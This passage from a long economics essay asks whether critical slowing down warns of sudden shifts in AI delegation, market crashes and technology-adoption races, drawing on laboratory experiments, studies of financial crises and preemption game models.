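| A quarter | 0.41 a year | 0.20 a year | about 0.47 | 0.31 a year |
| Half | 0.39 a year | 0.16 a year | just under 0.44 | about 0.15 a year |
| All | 0.36 a year | 0.12 a year | 0.431 (fold) | 0 |

The recovery rate falls by only 8 per cent before expectations can move the industry if no firms watch the count, but by about 60 per cent if half of them do. The mixture slows recovery more at any given threshold and keeps the industry in the low state until it is closer to the fold.

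The signal is still hard to detect. An observer would need nearly a century of readings if a quarter of firms watched the count, and roughly 15 years if half did, again judging by the rise in quarterly autocorrelation relative to its standard error. But if *c* fell by 0.02 a year, the industry would go from the first threshold to the danger point in four or five years. The variance is more promising, since it would grow about two and a half times if half of firms watched the count, provided the shocks stayed the same size.

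If *k* is below 4 because firms differ widely in how much adoption they need to see, adoption does not jump, but recovery can still slow. With *k* = 3 and all firms watching the count, the recovery rate falls from 0.43 a year at 5 per cent adoption to 0.125 at 50 per cent, then rises again. The quarterly autocorrelation would rise from 0.90 to 0.97 and then fall, without any jump in adoption. An observer who did not know how diverse the firms were could easily mistake the rise for a sign of an approaching tipping point.

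### How people forecast in the laboratory

A self-fulfilling switch requires people to look ahead and to agree. An Amsterdam experiment, reported in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, suggests they may agree quickly without looking very far ahead. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) placed 78 people, mostly students, in 13 markets of six. In each of 50 rounds, participants predicted the next price and earned more for more accurate predictions. They saw past prices and their own forecasts but not other people's, and had only a rough description of the market.

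In the seven markets where forecasts reinforced the price, it was

p = 60 + (20/21)(average forecast − 60) + a small random error.

In the other six markets, a minus sign replaced the first plus sign, so a higher average forecast lowered the price. In both kinds of market, only a forecast of 60 would come true.

In the markets with negative feedback, participants at first disagreed. Most members of a typical group did not forecast within 5 per cent of the price until the eighth round, but by then the price was close to 60 and usually stayed there. In the markets with positive feedback, most participants were that accurate by the fourth round, though the price was often far from 60 and went on to swing slowly around it. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues conclude in the published version, *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), that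 the direction of the feedback largely determines how a market behaves.

*Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) describes a reinforcing market in which participants soon agreed on a price of around 30. If all six predict 30, the formula gives a price of about 31.4. Although 30 is not the market's resting point, it is close to the next price, so participants have little reason to abandon that forecast.

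Hommes reports that a model with four simple forecasting rules reproduces both results. Where forecasts counteract one another, people who adjust their last forecast towards the latest price do best, and others copy that rule. Where forecasts reinforce one another, rules that extrapolate recent trends do best. Delegation resembles the reinforcing markets if people benefit more from delegating when others do too. However, the experimental markets had only one equilibrium, so the experiment could not show whether people would jump together from one equilibrium to another.

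Extrapolating a trend affects recovery differently from watching the current count. Suppose all firms in the delegation example project the present trend one year ahead. When a disturbance is dying away, they expect it to shrink further and so are less inclined to follow it. The recovery rate still falls markedly, from 0.42 a year at c = 0.541 to 0.19 at c = 0.439. If they projected the trend two years ahead, which is the average time between decisions, the rate would stay at 0.5 a year, with no slowing. Real firms can't read a trend that precisely from noisy figures, but the calculation shows that people can hide the signal without forming correct expectations.

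### Fifty agents based on GPT-5

Firms may increasingly ask AI systems what other firms will do. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how such systems forecast in a game with 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5. Each agent had a different private value for taking part, between 0 and 49. Agents that took part paid a price and gained a fixed amount, either 0.25 or 0.75, for every other participant. The agents first predicted the turnout, and the researchers compared these predictions with a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium, in which everybody expects the same turnout and that turnout occurs.

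Without a record of earlier rounds, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. The root-mean-square error was 6.7 participants when the gain from others was small and 14.0 when it was large. Part of that difference may arise because the same misjudgement of the payoffs produces a larger error when the gain is large. Raising the price by 1 then lowers equilibrium turnout by 4, compared with about 1.3 when the gain is small.

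A record of past rounds helped most when prices had moved steadily in one direction. With the larger gain and falling prices, the error dropped from 17.2 with the shortest history to 5.0 with the longest. When prices swung up and down while closing in on a middle value, it dropped only from 18.7 to 13.9. In that case, agents with the shortest history did worse than agents with none.

The agents seem to have relied on the record more than on working out the equilibrium. A firm that used such a system for forecasts might behave more like one that watches or extrapolates the count than like one with correct foresight. How its staff presented past adoption figures could also matter. But the game had no separate low and high equilibrium, because the gain from one more participant was smaller than the difference between neighbouring agents' values. It therefore tested forecasting, not whether AI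 agents would all switch together. Liu and colleagues found the same bias without history in a Qwen model, though later models may reason through the game better than either.

### Firms, households and states

Slowing down seems most likely where many households decide separately and rely on recent experience. Bolt and colleagues cite surveys in which American homeowners' expectations for the next year and the next ten years were unrealistically high during the housing boom. Households also make enough decisions to produce a usable record. If people hand their tax returns or medical questions to AI because friends already do, an observer could reasonably look for slower recovery after outages or scandals.

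Firms are harder to classify. A small accounting practice may copy similar practices, while an investor in a data centre has to estimate demand years ahead. Larger firms can spread the cost of a good forecast over more business, so they are more likely to pay for one. Most firms could then be watching the count while a minority that looks ahead employs most of the workers, so φ should be weighted by how much work each firm might delegate.

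Laboratory participants also had 50 rounds to learn, with feedback after each. A firm that reorganises every few years gets no such practice, and before a new kind of delegation begins, the firm has hardly any trend to extrapolate. It may rely on a published forecast instead. If its competitors use the same forecast, the firms' expectations could agree even though none of them has worked out what the others will do.

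The mix of forecasting methods can also change suddenly. As in Brock and Hommes's crop market, firms have little reason to pay for forecasts while adoption is steady, so φ may be high in quiet years. A striking product launch could then persuade many firms to start looking ahead at the same time. At c = 0.48, a self-fulfilling path to high delegation exists if no firms watch the count, but not if a quarter of them do. A change in how firms forecast could therefore make a switch possible with no change in the technology or its price, and statistics from the quiet years would no longer reflect how the industry behaves.

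States probably fit the forward-looking model best. A government considering whether to give AI a larger part in its military command has strong reasons to ask what its rivals will have done in five years, and it can afford analysts to study this. Rival governments may still forecast wrongly or disagree. But a handful of governments making rare and partly secret decisions would not produce enough small disturbances for anyone to measure a recovery rate, even if they all simply copied what they saw.

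## Tests before market crashes, financial crises and currency collapses

Financial markets are an obvious place to test whether slowing down comes before sudden social change, because stock exchanges produce new data all day and their crashes can be dated.

The 2011 draft by Bolt and colleagues included a weak test of this kind. They plotted the standard deviation and autocorrelation over 20 and 60 days around four crashes and noted that the autocorrelation stayed far from 1. But they appear to have used daily returns, the percentage changes in price. Returns in a busy market have an autocorrelation near zero in good times and bad, because anyone who could predict tomorrow's change from today's would trade on it. Their result is therefore little evidence for or against slowing down. Cees Diks, who worked on the draft, later took part in a more careful test that used price levels.

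### Four crises and a thousand artificial histories

In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (2018), Diks, Hommes and Wang studied Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. They took the logarithm of each daily series, subtracted a smoothed trend and tracked three indicators in a moving window: lag-1 autocorrelation, standard deviation, and mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear links between successive values. They did this for the last 200 trading days before each crisis and again for the last 500, each time with a window half as long as the period.

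They used Kendall's τ to measure whether an indicator was rising. It is the share of all pairs of dates in which the indicator rose from the earlier date to the later one, minus the share in which it fell. Over the 200 days before Black Monday, τ was 0.78 for autocorrelation, so the later value was higher in 89 per cent of pairs. It was 0.65 for mutual information and 0.39 for the standard deviation.

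Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so an indicator that drifts up by accident keeps drifting for a while, and even trends as strong as these can arise by chance. Diks and colleagues allowed for this by drawing daily returns at random to build 1,000 artificial price histories, then repeating the whole analysis on each. The table gives the results for autocorrelation. A "chance" of 0.045 means that 4.5 per cent of the artificial histories had a trend at least as high as the real one.

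| Crisis and series | Trend over 200 days (τ) | Chance | Trend over 500 days (τ) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.84 |
| Asian crisis, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Dot-com crash, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008, TED spread (a measure of credit risk) | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
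| 2008, VIX (expected share volatility) | −0.60 | 0.87 | −0.51 | 0.83 |

Before Black Monday, only the rise in autocorrelation was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The p-values were 0.052 for mutual information and 0.31 for the standard deviation. The rise in autocorrelation held for many choices of window and smoothing around the 200-day sample, but autocorrelation fell over 500 days.

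One other result, a rise in mutual information in the TED spread before 2008, passed at first, with a p-value of 0.018. Diks and colleagues traced it to a brief period of unusually large swings near the end of the first half of the sample, which distorted how their software sorted values into ten bins. After they corrected for this, τ dropped from 0.77 to −0.14. They ran 36 of these comparisons across all three indicators, so about two should pass a 5 per cent test by luck, and two did, including the spurious one.

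The smoothing also affects what the autocorrelation means. A random walk has no stable level to return to. But after subtracting a trend as Diks and colleagues did, with a bandwidth of ten days, the remainder has an autocorrelation of about 0.80, well within the range they measured before Black Monday. Most of the apparent recovery in a share index may therefore be a return to the researchers' own smoothed line.

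### Rising variance, with many false alarms

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues analysed the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and four other American and European indices before the more recent crashes. For each crash they took about four years of daily data up to the index's peak and measured the trends in autocorrelation and variance over the final 250 days. Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Variance rose before every crash, though the statistical support was weaker for the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ than for the Dow.

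They then searched 115 years of the Dow and found sixteen periods in which the variance and the strength of slow fluctuations both had a τ above 0.9. Five came before the four great crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were not followed by a crash or crisis. The τ for autocorrelation never exceeded 0.9.

Counting nine of the sixteen signals as successes is generous. One of the nine ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash it was counted as a warning of. Another began in December 1995 and was still running when technology shares fell in March 2000, so an investor who sold when it began would have missed more than four years of rising prices. A third was counted as a warning of a crisis in Israel in 1983. Only seven of the sixteen signals began within a year of the event assigned to them.

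Guttal and colleagues suggest that the random shocks had been growing, which would raise the variance but not the autocorrelation. They illustrate this with a model market that has a high and a low stable state. The market stays far from a fold, but growing shocks eventually push it from one state to the other.

They also simulated a market in which optimists and pessimists copy one another and the mood sometimes flips. In 5,000 simulated crashes, none of the indicators rose consistently. The shocks in that model were large but did not grow, so a crash can happen without any signal even when shocks are not growing.

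*Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?* (Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, 2016) examined the American stock market and ten European ones from October 2002 to July 2007, just before the financial crisis. Autocorrelation gave a useful signal only in Portugal. In several other countries it rose sharply in late 2005 and early 2006, before a brief fall in May 2006 that Gatfaoui and colleagues do not regard as a transition.

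The variance showed no clear change when they expressed prices as logarithms, but it rose in eight of the eleven countries when they used cumulative returns. The clearest failure was the United States, where the crisis began. Arithmetic may explain part of the difference between the two measures. If an index doubles and its daily percentage swings stay the same, the variance of its level quadruples, but the variance of its logarithm does not change. The same effect may have contributed to the false alarms on the Dow, since Guttal and colleagues describe working with daily closing values. Five of the seven false alarms came between 1945 and 1970, when American share prices mostly rose.

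### House sales

The best-known positive result comes from housing. Tan and Cheong (2014), in *Critical slowing down associated with regime shifts in the US housing market*, reported strong signals in building permits, the number of homes sold and the share sold at a gain. These signals accompanied a series of shifts, from the spread of subprime mortgages in 2003–04 to the crisis of 2007–08. Weaker signals appeared in 1997–98 and 2000–01, which Tan and Cheong connect to money that flowed into the United States during the Asian crisis, then into technology shares and finally into housing. In a test of the method as an alarm, these weaker signals might count as false alarms because American house prices did not collapse on either occasion.

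Guttal and colleagues questioned whether the result would hold with other choices of window and smoothing. Tan and Cheong (2016) reported in a follow-up, *The Regime Shift Associated with the 2004–2008 US Housing Market Bubble*, that it did. They computed four signals from home sales in many American cities, using two-year windows moved a month at a time. Before subprime lending jumped in October 2003, the only signal that rose significantly was spectral reddening, a shift towards slower fluctuations. Autocorrelation became significant only later, perhaps because a two-year window reacts slowly. Before September 2008, autocorrelation, reddening and skewness all rose significantly, but the standard deviation did not.

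The second signal is less impressive as a forecast because Tan and Cheong estimate that prices began to fall around March 2007, so the statistics may reflect a decline that everybody could already see. The first signal is more interesting because it came before most people were worried, but it still needs a comparison with housing markets that had no bubble.

### Exchange rates

Daily data may miss signals that last only a few days. Wen and colleagues (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, tested this on the yen's exchange rate with the Australian dollar from 1996 to 2010 and with the Swiss franc in 2008 and 2009. They used prices recorded seconds apart and counted the top 5 per cent of moves as large. The Australian dollar's steepest fall, on October 6, 2008, came after up to three days of signals. When they sampled the data less often than every two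 minutes, such signals became unreliable, and many disappeared.

A large move was 1.73 to 11.93 times as likely after a recent signal as without one. The lowest figure is for autocorrelation in the Swiss franc, where the chance of a large move was at most 5 per cent without a signal and therefore below 9 per cent after one. The highest is for variance in the Australian dollar from 2005 to 2010. But when Wen and colleagues drew random trial periods of 250 trading days from the same data, that indicator was better than useless in only 66 per cent of them. Its success probably came largely from the turmoil of 2008. They also chose their settings to perform well on the data they used for evaluation, so a trader applying the method to new data should expect weaker results.

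Both exchange rates floated, whereas the classic currency collapse is the end of a fixed rate. Testing for slowing down before that kind of collapse would require other data, because the government holds the rate still until the day it gives up. Reserves are one candidate, but if a central bank meets all demand, each day's purchases and sales add up and nothing pulls the total back to normal. The autocorrelation is then close to 1 from the start, so it has little room to rise as a warning. In the older theory of currency crises, reserves decline in a straight line until the attack, so an observer should watch how much is left. Bank deposits may suit the method better, since payments in and out of a healthy bank roughly balance. A rough check of payments between American banks before March 2023 showed no build-up.

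### Bitcoin cascades and Korean retail traders

*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studied seven crashes in bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. Traders in these markets borrow heavily. When the price falls far enough, the exchange sells their positions automatically, which pushes the price down further and forces more sales. On October 10, 2025, such a cascade wiped out more than $19 billion of positions within hours after the United States unexpectedly announced tariffs on China.

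Garcia Seuma tested minute-by-minute prices over the last one to three days before each of seven crashes, using 39 combinations of settings. The autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67 to 85 per cent of the combinations before five of the crashes, but in only 3 and 10 per cent before the other two. Those two crashes, in February and October 2025, followed sudden tariff news. A third tariff crash, in April 2025, came around a date that traders knew in advance and had the most consistent signal of all seven.

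This suggests that slowing down appears when trouble builds up over hours or days and is absent when news arrives without warning. However, the significance tests for price did not account for the overlap between windows, which had made many of Diks and colleagues' trends look convincing. If accidental trends are equally likely to point upwards or downwards, at least five out of seven would point upwards about 23 per cent of the time. Garcia Seuma also drew the division between the two types after seeing the results, and presents it as a hypothesis.

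The ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling became less variable before all six crashes for which data existed, as trading became consistently one-sided. In a stricter test, Garcia Seuma compared these declines with 300 ordinary moments. Four of the six were more extreme than 95 per cent of the ordinary moments, but the other two looked much like ordinary trading. Critical slowing down predicts a rise in variability before a crash, not a decline.

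*The Physics of Price Discovery* examines herding among small investors in South Korea. Kang (2026) combined the autocorrelation and variance of their net purchases into a warning score and tested it on 1,259 trading days from 2020 to 2025. The score was meant to predict when purchases by institutions would stop raising prices and start to precede falls, a shift that happened 163 times. Its performance was 0.504 five days ahead and 0.560 twenty days ahead, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

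Kang's explanation is that herding starts too explosively for a signal to accumulate. The score also used windows of only 20 days. An autocorrelation estimated from 20 readings has a standard error of about 0.2, so only a very large rise would stand out. The events were changes in how trading affects prices, which are not necessarily crashes.

### Four explanations for the missing signal

Diks and colleagues list five reasons why they found so little evidence of slowing down. The first four are that the method approximates a complicated system by a simple linear one, that shocks can cause an early jump, that a single series may miss what happens across a market, and that prices behave like random walks anyway. The last is self-fulfilling expectations, and here they call traders "atoms that can think". The results from all these markets leave four main candidate explanations, which make different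 predictions.

| Explanation | Autocorrelation before a crash | Variance before a crash | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs switch suddenly | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Expectations about other traders change first, without important news |
| Random shocks grow | No rise | Rises, for fast and slow fluctuations alike | Ordinary daily moves get larger |
| Traders remove predictable patterns | No rise in prices | Could go either way | Signals survive in quantities that nobody can trade |
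| The tests are too weak | Rises, but researchers often miss it | Rises, but researchers often miss it | Longer records and pooled crises reveal it |

A flat autocorrelation is consistent with every explanation in the table. To support the first, a researcher would need to know what traders expected other traders to do, and none of these studies measured that. If variance does rise before crashes, as Guttal and colleagues found, growing shocks explain it more directly than a switch in beliefs. But traders who are unsure about one another may also trade more erratically, in which case rising variance cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

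Traders can hide slowing down even where it exists. Suppose a share's price closed a tenth of any gap from its normal level each day. When it was 5 per cent too low, a buyer could expect to gain about 0.5 per cent by the next day. Plenty of people would buy, and the gap would close at once. The only deviations left would be those too small or too slow for traders to profit from after costs, and the price would resemble a random walk however close the market was to a fold. This reasoning partly fits the housing data. Tan and Cheong found reddening in the number of homes sold and the proportion sold at a gain, but not in the median price. However, houses are expensive to trade, so speculators cannot easily remove patterns from their prices.

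Some of the failures must be due to weak tests. The 200-day samples of Diks and colleagues contain only two non-overlapping 100-day windows. If the autocorrelation truly rose from 0.80 in one to 0.90 in the other, a simple comparison would detect the rise less than a third of the time. Taking prices every minute doesn't help if a market needs weeks to recover from a disturbance, because 200 days still contain only a few recoveries. More frequent data help when recoveries are fast, which may be why Wen and colleagues needed them. Guttal and colleagues also tried one-minute data for several of their crashes and still found no slowing down.

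But if slowing down were always present and just hard to detect, most of the measured trends should still point upwards. Only three of the twelve in the table above do. The trends are not independent, since half of them concern 2008, but they provide no evidence of a hidden rise.

The two bitcoin crashes that gave no slowing-down warning can also be explained without a self-fulfilling shift in expectations. Each followed important news, and in October 2025 the exchanges' automatic selling caused much of the remaining fall. Traders may also have sold because they expected others to sell, but the price record is not enough to separate the effect of that motive from the effects of the news and the forced sales.

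### Crises that build up gradually

The strong conclusion of the argument about expectations is that slowing down will usually be absent before social transitions. The bitcoin study offers the most direct evidence against it. Two of the five crashes with a price signal accompanied the collapses of the TerraUSD currency and the FTX exchange, both of which involved runs. Expectations about what other people would do presumably mattered a great deal in each, yet the autocorrelation still rose before the price of bitcoin fell. However, the runs were probably under way during the days that Garcia Seuma measured, so the signal may reflect news spreading through the bitcoin market, and it does not show that an FTX depositor could have seen the run coming.

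The bitcoin result, the housing result and the 200 days before Black Monday make it hard to defend "usually absent" as a general rule. Each of the three has a weakness, and a careful placebo test could still show that the bitcoin signal was not a real warning. The failures to find warnings before stock-market crashes are weaker evidence for "usually absent" than their number suggests, because several of the studies examined the same few crashes.

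Market prices are also a poor guide to delegation. If a share price recovered predictably, traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. Nobody can trade on the proportion of firms that let AI read their contracts, so a predictable recovery in that proportion could persist. The number of homes sold is a closer comparison because it counts decisions that many people make separately and slowly. It is also one of the few series in which researchers have reported slowing down before a crisis.

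## Races to adopt first and adoption in clusters

Firms that might hand work to AI often compete for the same customers, so one may hurry to adopt before a rival does and takes its clients. Economists call this preemption. The argument about expectations assumes that delegation becomes more profitable as others delegate, but here each adopter makes adoption less profitable for the rest. Adoption can still be sudden, with no slowing down beforehand.

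### Two firms and a falling cost

*On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes the basic trade-off. A new technology becomes cheaper to adopt over time, but the firm that adopts first can profit at its rival's expense.

Suppose adoption costs 100 today and the cost falls by 8 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Each of two identical firms earns nothing from the technology until it adopts, 3 a year while it is the only adopter, and 1.2 a year once both have adopted. The interest rate is 2 per cent. These numbers are scaled down from an illustration in Steg (2015), *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*.

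A firm without a rival should wait as long as a year's delay saves more than the 3 a year it would earn by adopting. Each year of delay saves 8 per cent of the cost through the falling price and 2 per cent in interest, so the firm adopts when the cost reaches 30, after 15.0 years. A firm whose rival already has the technology would earn only 1.2 a year, so it waits until the cost reaches 12, after 26.5 years.

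If the firms must commit to their dates in advance, one adopts after 15.0 years and the other after 26.5, and neither could gain by changing its date alone. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, showed that identical, perfectly informed firms adopt in sequence like this whenever adoption is worth less the more firms have adopted.

But the leader's profits are worth 35.8 in today's money and the follower's only 28.3. If the firms can see and react to each other's moves, the follower would rather adopt just before year 15, the leader would then move earlier still, and so on. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found that this threat makes the two positions equally valuable. The race therefore ends at the date *t* at which the extra earnings from being first just cover the extra cost of paying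 early:

150(e^(−0.02t) − e^(−0.53)) = 100(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−2.65)).

The solution is 7.2 years. The leader pays 56 instead of 30, and both firms end up with 28.3. In Krugman's older model of a currency attack, speculators bring the attack forward in the same way, until there is no profit left in being early.

If the cost fell faster, the race would make less difference to the dates.

| Yearly fall in cost | First adoption if firms commit in advance | First adoption in a race | Second adoption in both cases |
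|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 15.0 years | 7.2 years | 26.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 5.7 years | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

An observer would see no adopters and then one. Anyone who knew the costs and profits could calculate the date of that first adoption, but the adoption count has no recovery rate to measure, because adoption in this model is irreversible. If one firm adopted by accident in year 3, the count would stay one too high until year 7.2, when the scheduled count would rise to one and match it.

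### Two firms that could both wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that firms may avoid the race if being first is worth little enough. Suppose each firm has an old business that earns 0.6 a year, which it loses if its rival adopts first, and that a sole adopter earns 2.2 a year instead of 3. A race then leads to the first adoption after 13.1 years and is worth 35.2 to each firm. If both firms instead wait 35.2 years and adopt on the same day, the outcome is worth 41.9 to each. A firm that adopted earlier, even at the best moment, would get only 41.0, so waiting together is also an equilibrium. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) describes this outcome as coordination on joint late adoption.

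In this case beliefs alone can cause a sudden change. Between years 13.1 and 26.5, each firm would rather lead than follow. If a false rumour in year 20 persuaded one of them that the other was about to adopt, it would adopt at once. Adoption would have been zero until then, and the technology and its price would be the same as the day before.

Firms will hold back together only if they have profits from their existing business to protect. A newcomer without such profits would do better to adopt while the others wait, so established law firms might hold back only until a start-up entered their market.

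Uncertainty about demand adds another danger. Steg shows that two firms may be waiting for demand to rise further when it instead falls to a level at which the first adopter would have the market to itself for a while. Both then want to be first, so the fall in demand can trigger investment that the firms had been delaying.

### Three firms, two of which adopt on the same day

A race to adopt first keeps adoption dates apart when there are two firms and neither has existing profits to lose. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) showed in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* that with three or more such firms, the race can push the dates together. In one example, adoption costs 20,000 at the start, the cost falls by 24 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A sole adopter earns 440 a year, two adopters earn 300 each, and three earn 150 each.

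The last firm adopts after 15.9 years. Being second is so much better than being last that the race for second place brings the second adoption forward to year 11.0. A firm would have to adopt even earlier to have the market to itself for a while, but a sole adopter's ideal date is year 11.4, so adopting before year 11.0 would cost more than it brought in. Two firms therefore adopt on the same day. If two adopters earned only 240 each, the three firms would adopt separately, at years 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9.

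No firm in this example copies or learns from a rival. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point to earlier studies of machine tools, cash machines and supermarket scanners, which found that firms adopted sooner after a rival had done so. The earlier researchers attributed this to spillovers or information passing between firms, but a race to adopt first could have produced the same pattern.

### Rushes in large groups

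When hundreds of firms are involved, no single rival matters much, but a firm's place in the order of adoption still may. In *Greed, Fear, and Rushes*, Park and Smith (2009) model each person's payoff as the product of two terms. One depends on the date and peaks at a "harvest time", the best moment to act if order did not matter. The other depends on the share *q* who have already acted and is highest somewhere in the middle. Park and Smith call people fearful if acting first gives a higher payoff than the average place in the order, and greedy if acting last does. They apply the model to bank runs, bubbles and hiring, but it could also describe firms deciding when to adopt.

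After the harvest time, waiting costs money, so people spread out their moves only if a later place in the order pays more. Once later places start to pay less, nothing makes up for the delay, and everyone who is left moves at once. Before the harvest time, the incentives are reversed, and people rush to move at the start.

In their running example, the payoff for place is 4/3 − θ + 2θq − q², and the payoff for timing is (t + 1)e^(−t/10), which peaks at t = 9. A higher θ favours those who move later. Solving the model for two values of θ gives the following paths.

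| Share that has acted | Fearful group (θ = 0.3) | Greedy group (θ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rush | Nobody | 7 per cent at t = 15, 23 per cent at t = 20 |
| The rush | From 0 to 45 per cent at t = 1.8 | From 55 to 100 per cent at t = 23.5 |
| After the rush | The rest by t = 9, at a falling rate | Nobody left |

An observer would therefore get no warning of an early rush. The adoption rate would climb before a late rush, and Park and Smith cite evidence that funds sold at a growing pace before the dot-com crash. But adoption also accelerates when a technology gets cheaper, so a rising rate would not by itself show that a rush was coming.

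Statistics that detect slowing down would not warn of a rush in this model. Firms choose their adoption dates without seeing what others do, and they cannot reverse their choice. If 2 per cent of firms adopted early by accident, the others would not react and the early firms would remain adopters. The disturbance would last just as long whether a rush was near or far off.

### When nobody knows who else is ready

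A group can also delay acting long after every member privately expects change. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied professional investors who discover one by one that a share price is too high. None knows whether they found out early or late. The price keeps rising until enough of them have sold, and then it crashes.

Each investor wants to sell just before the crash. If the bubble beats a safe investment by 0.1 per cent a day and a crash would cost 20 per cent, it pays to stay in while the chance of a crash that day is below 0.5 per cent. Suppose investors learn of the bubble at a steady rate over 100 days, each waits 80 days before selling, and the crash comes when 40 per cent have sold. Selling starts on day 80 and the crash comes on day 120, 20 days after the last investor found out. If they had all learned on the same day, each would have tried to sell before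 the others and the bubble would have collapsed immediately.

The price follows a smooth path until day 120, with no disturbances whose recovery could be timed. Someone who could see the investors' holdings would learn more, because the share of investors who had sold would rise by one percentage point a day from day 80. As in a bank run, public news can have an outsized effect, in this case because it lets investors sell at the same time.

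Professional fees might behave similarly. A law firm may know that AI can review contracts cheaply, yet keep charging for junior lawyers' time while clients still pay for it. If enough firms quietly prepared lower prices, one large client's public demand for a discount could make fees fall everywhere within weeks. Fee records would give no warning of this, but inspecting the firms' internal tools might.

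### Separating a race from other causes

Firms can adopt at around the same time without racing. The cost may fall for all of them, or they may learn from one another's results. A shared software supplier may add an AI feature to a product they already use, so that they all start in the same month. They may also copy one another for appearances, even if adopting gives them no competitive advantage.

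These explanations predict different things about firms that do not compete with each other. A hospital can learn as much from a successful scanner in a distant city as from one across the street, but only the one across the street takes its patients. If nearby adoptions lead the hospital to buy sooner and distant ones do not, learning is an unlikely explanation. If hospitals with no local rivals buy at the same time as hospitals that have them, a fall in cost is more plausible than a race. And if a supplier's new feature is the cause, customers of other suppliers should not start buying too.

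Researchers have measured preemption in a few older industries. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* examines when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. Competition substantially changed when hospitals bought them, mostly because rivals' scanners took business away. The desire to buy before rivals did explained a significant but small part of the change.

The effect was larger for American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2021), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, looked for it in mid-sized towns, where owners were least sure whether a competitor would come. A small town presumably has room for only one cinema, and in a large town no owner can keep competitors out. Early entry followed this pattern. The journal version estimates that preemption raised early entry by up to 40 per cent. According to the working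 paper, preemption did not change the number of cinemas in the long run, but it raised entry costs by 5 per cent on average and reduced the value of a cinema business by 1 per cent.

Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, tracked the adoption of a fuel-saving kiln in the American cement industry from 1953 to 2013 and found that plants with many nearby competitors were less likely to install it. Their explanation is that competition can leave each plant with too little business to recover the kiln's cost.

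These three industries provide little evidence that rivalry usually causes stampedes. They do suggest that stampedes are more likely in markets with few firms, where an early move could keep a competitor out.

### Is AI adoption a race?

In the two-firm example, the leader holds off its rival because it cannot reverse its adoption. A subscription to an AI tool that a firm can cancel next month does not deter rivals. Building a data centre or dismissing a whole team is much harder to undo, so preemption is more plausible among the companies that build AI infrastructure than among those that rent the tools. Even among the builders, the race may not use up all the profit. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite work by David Mills, who found that firms can keep most of the gains of a monopoly if investment has to proceed in separate steps, because threatening to enter then costs money.

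*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that AI adoption among these large listed American companies has more than quadrupled from 5 per cent in 2022. Adoption was very rapid in the technology sector and slow but accelerating elsewhere. A race among technology companies would explain this pattern, but they may also have adopted AI faster because they already had the right engineers and data.

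Some of the clustering has causes unrelated to rivals. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimates that remote work makes firms more likely to hire people with generative AI skills, and that the effect also holds for particular occupations within the same firm. Companies that moved to remote work at the same time may therefore also adopt AI at about the same time. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on firms' use of ChatGPT, considers whether larger firms and those that rely more on intangible assets, such as software and know-how, adopt earlier. A researcher who ignored such similarities between firms could easily mistake the resulting clusters for a race.

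Direct evidence that one company's adoption of AI speeds up its competitors' is much harder to find. Executives' explanations would do little to settle the question, because a rival's move, like Block's job cuts, gives them information about the tools as well as a reason to fear losing customers. To separate these two effects, researchers could compare how companies respond to equally informative announcements from competitors and from firms in unrelated markets.

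The usual reasons for waiting (cheaper tools and the chance to learn from others' mistakes) still apply in a race. In the two-firm example, the follower ends up exactly as well off as the leader, because it pays 12 for what cost the leader 56. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports a "J-curve" in profitability, with costs coming before gains, among companies that have built AI deeply into their operations. It also predicts that the high cost of capable models will delay many uses.

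How much a company loses by waiting to adopt AI depends on what it would have learned by using it. *How Organizations Use AI* describes firms as still working out where AI belongs in their workflow, and warns against equating rapid adoption with an immediate change in productivity. If consultants and former employees of early adopters carry those lessons to other firms, latecomers can catch up quickly and firms have little reason to race. A head start is worth more when each firm has to learn by reorganising its own work, so a rumour about a rival is then more likely to set off a rush.

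## Management fashion, bandwagons and information cascades

Firms may also copy one another when there is nothing to gain from being first. A manager who sees competitors hand work to AI may assume they know something about it, or may worry about looking outdated to investors and clients. AI may also become more profitable once others use it, because suppliers and clients have adapted to it, which is another case of strategic complementarity. Any of these motives can produce a sudden rush, but a rush based on guesses about what others know is much easier to reverse than one in which each firm profits from the others' choices.

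### When a firm should ignore its own evidence

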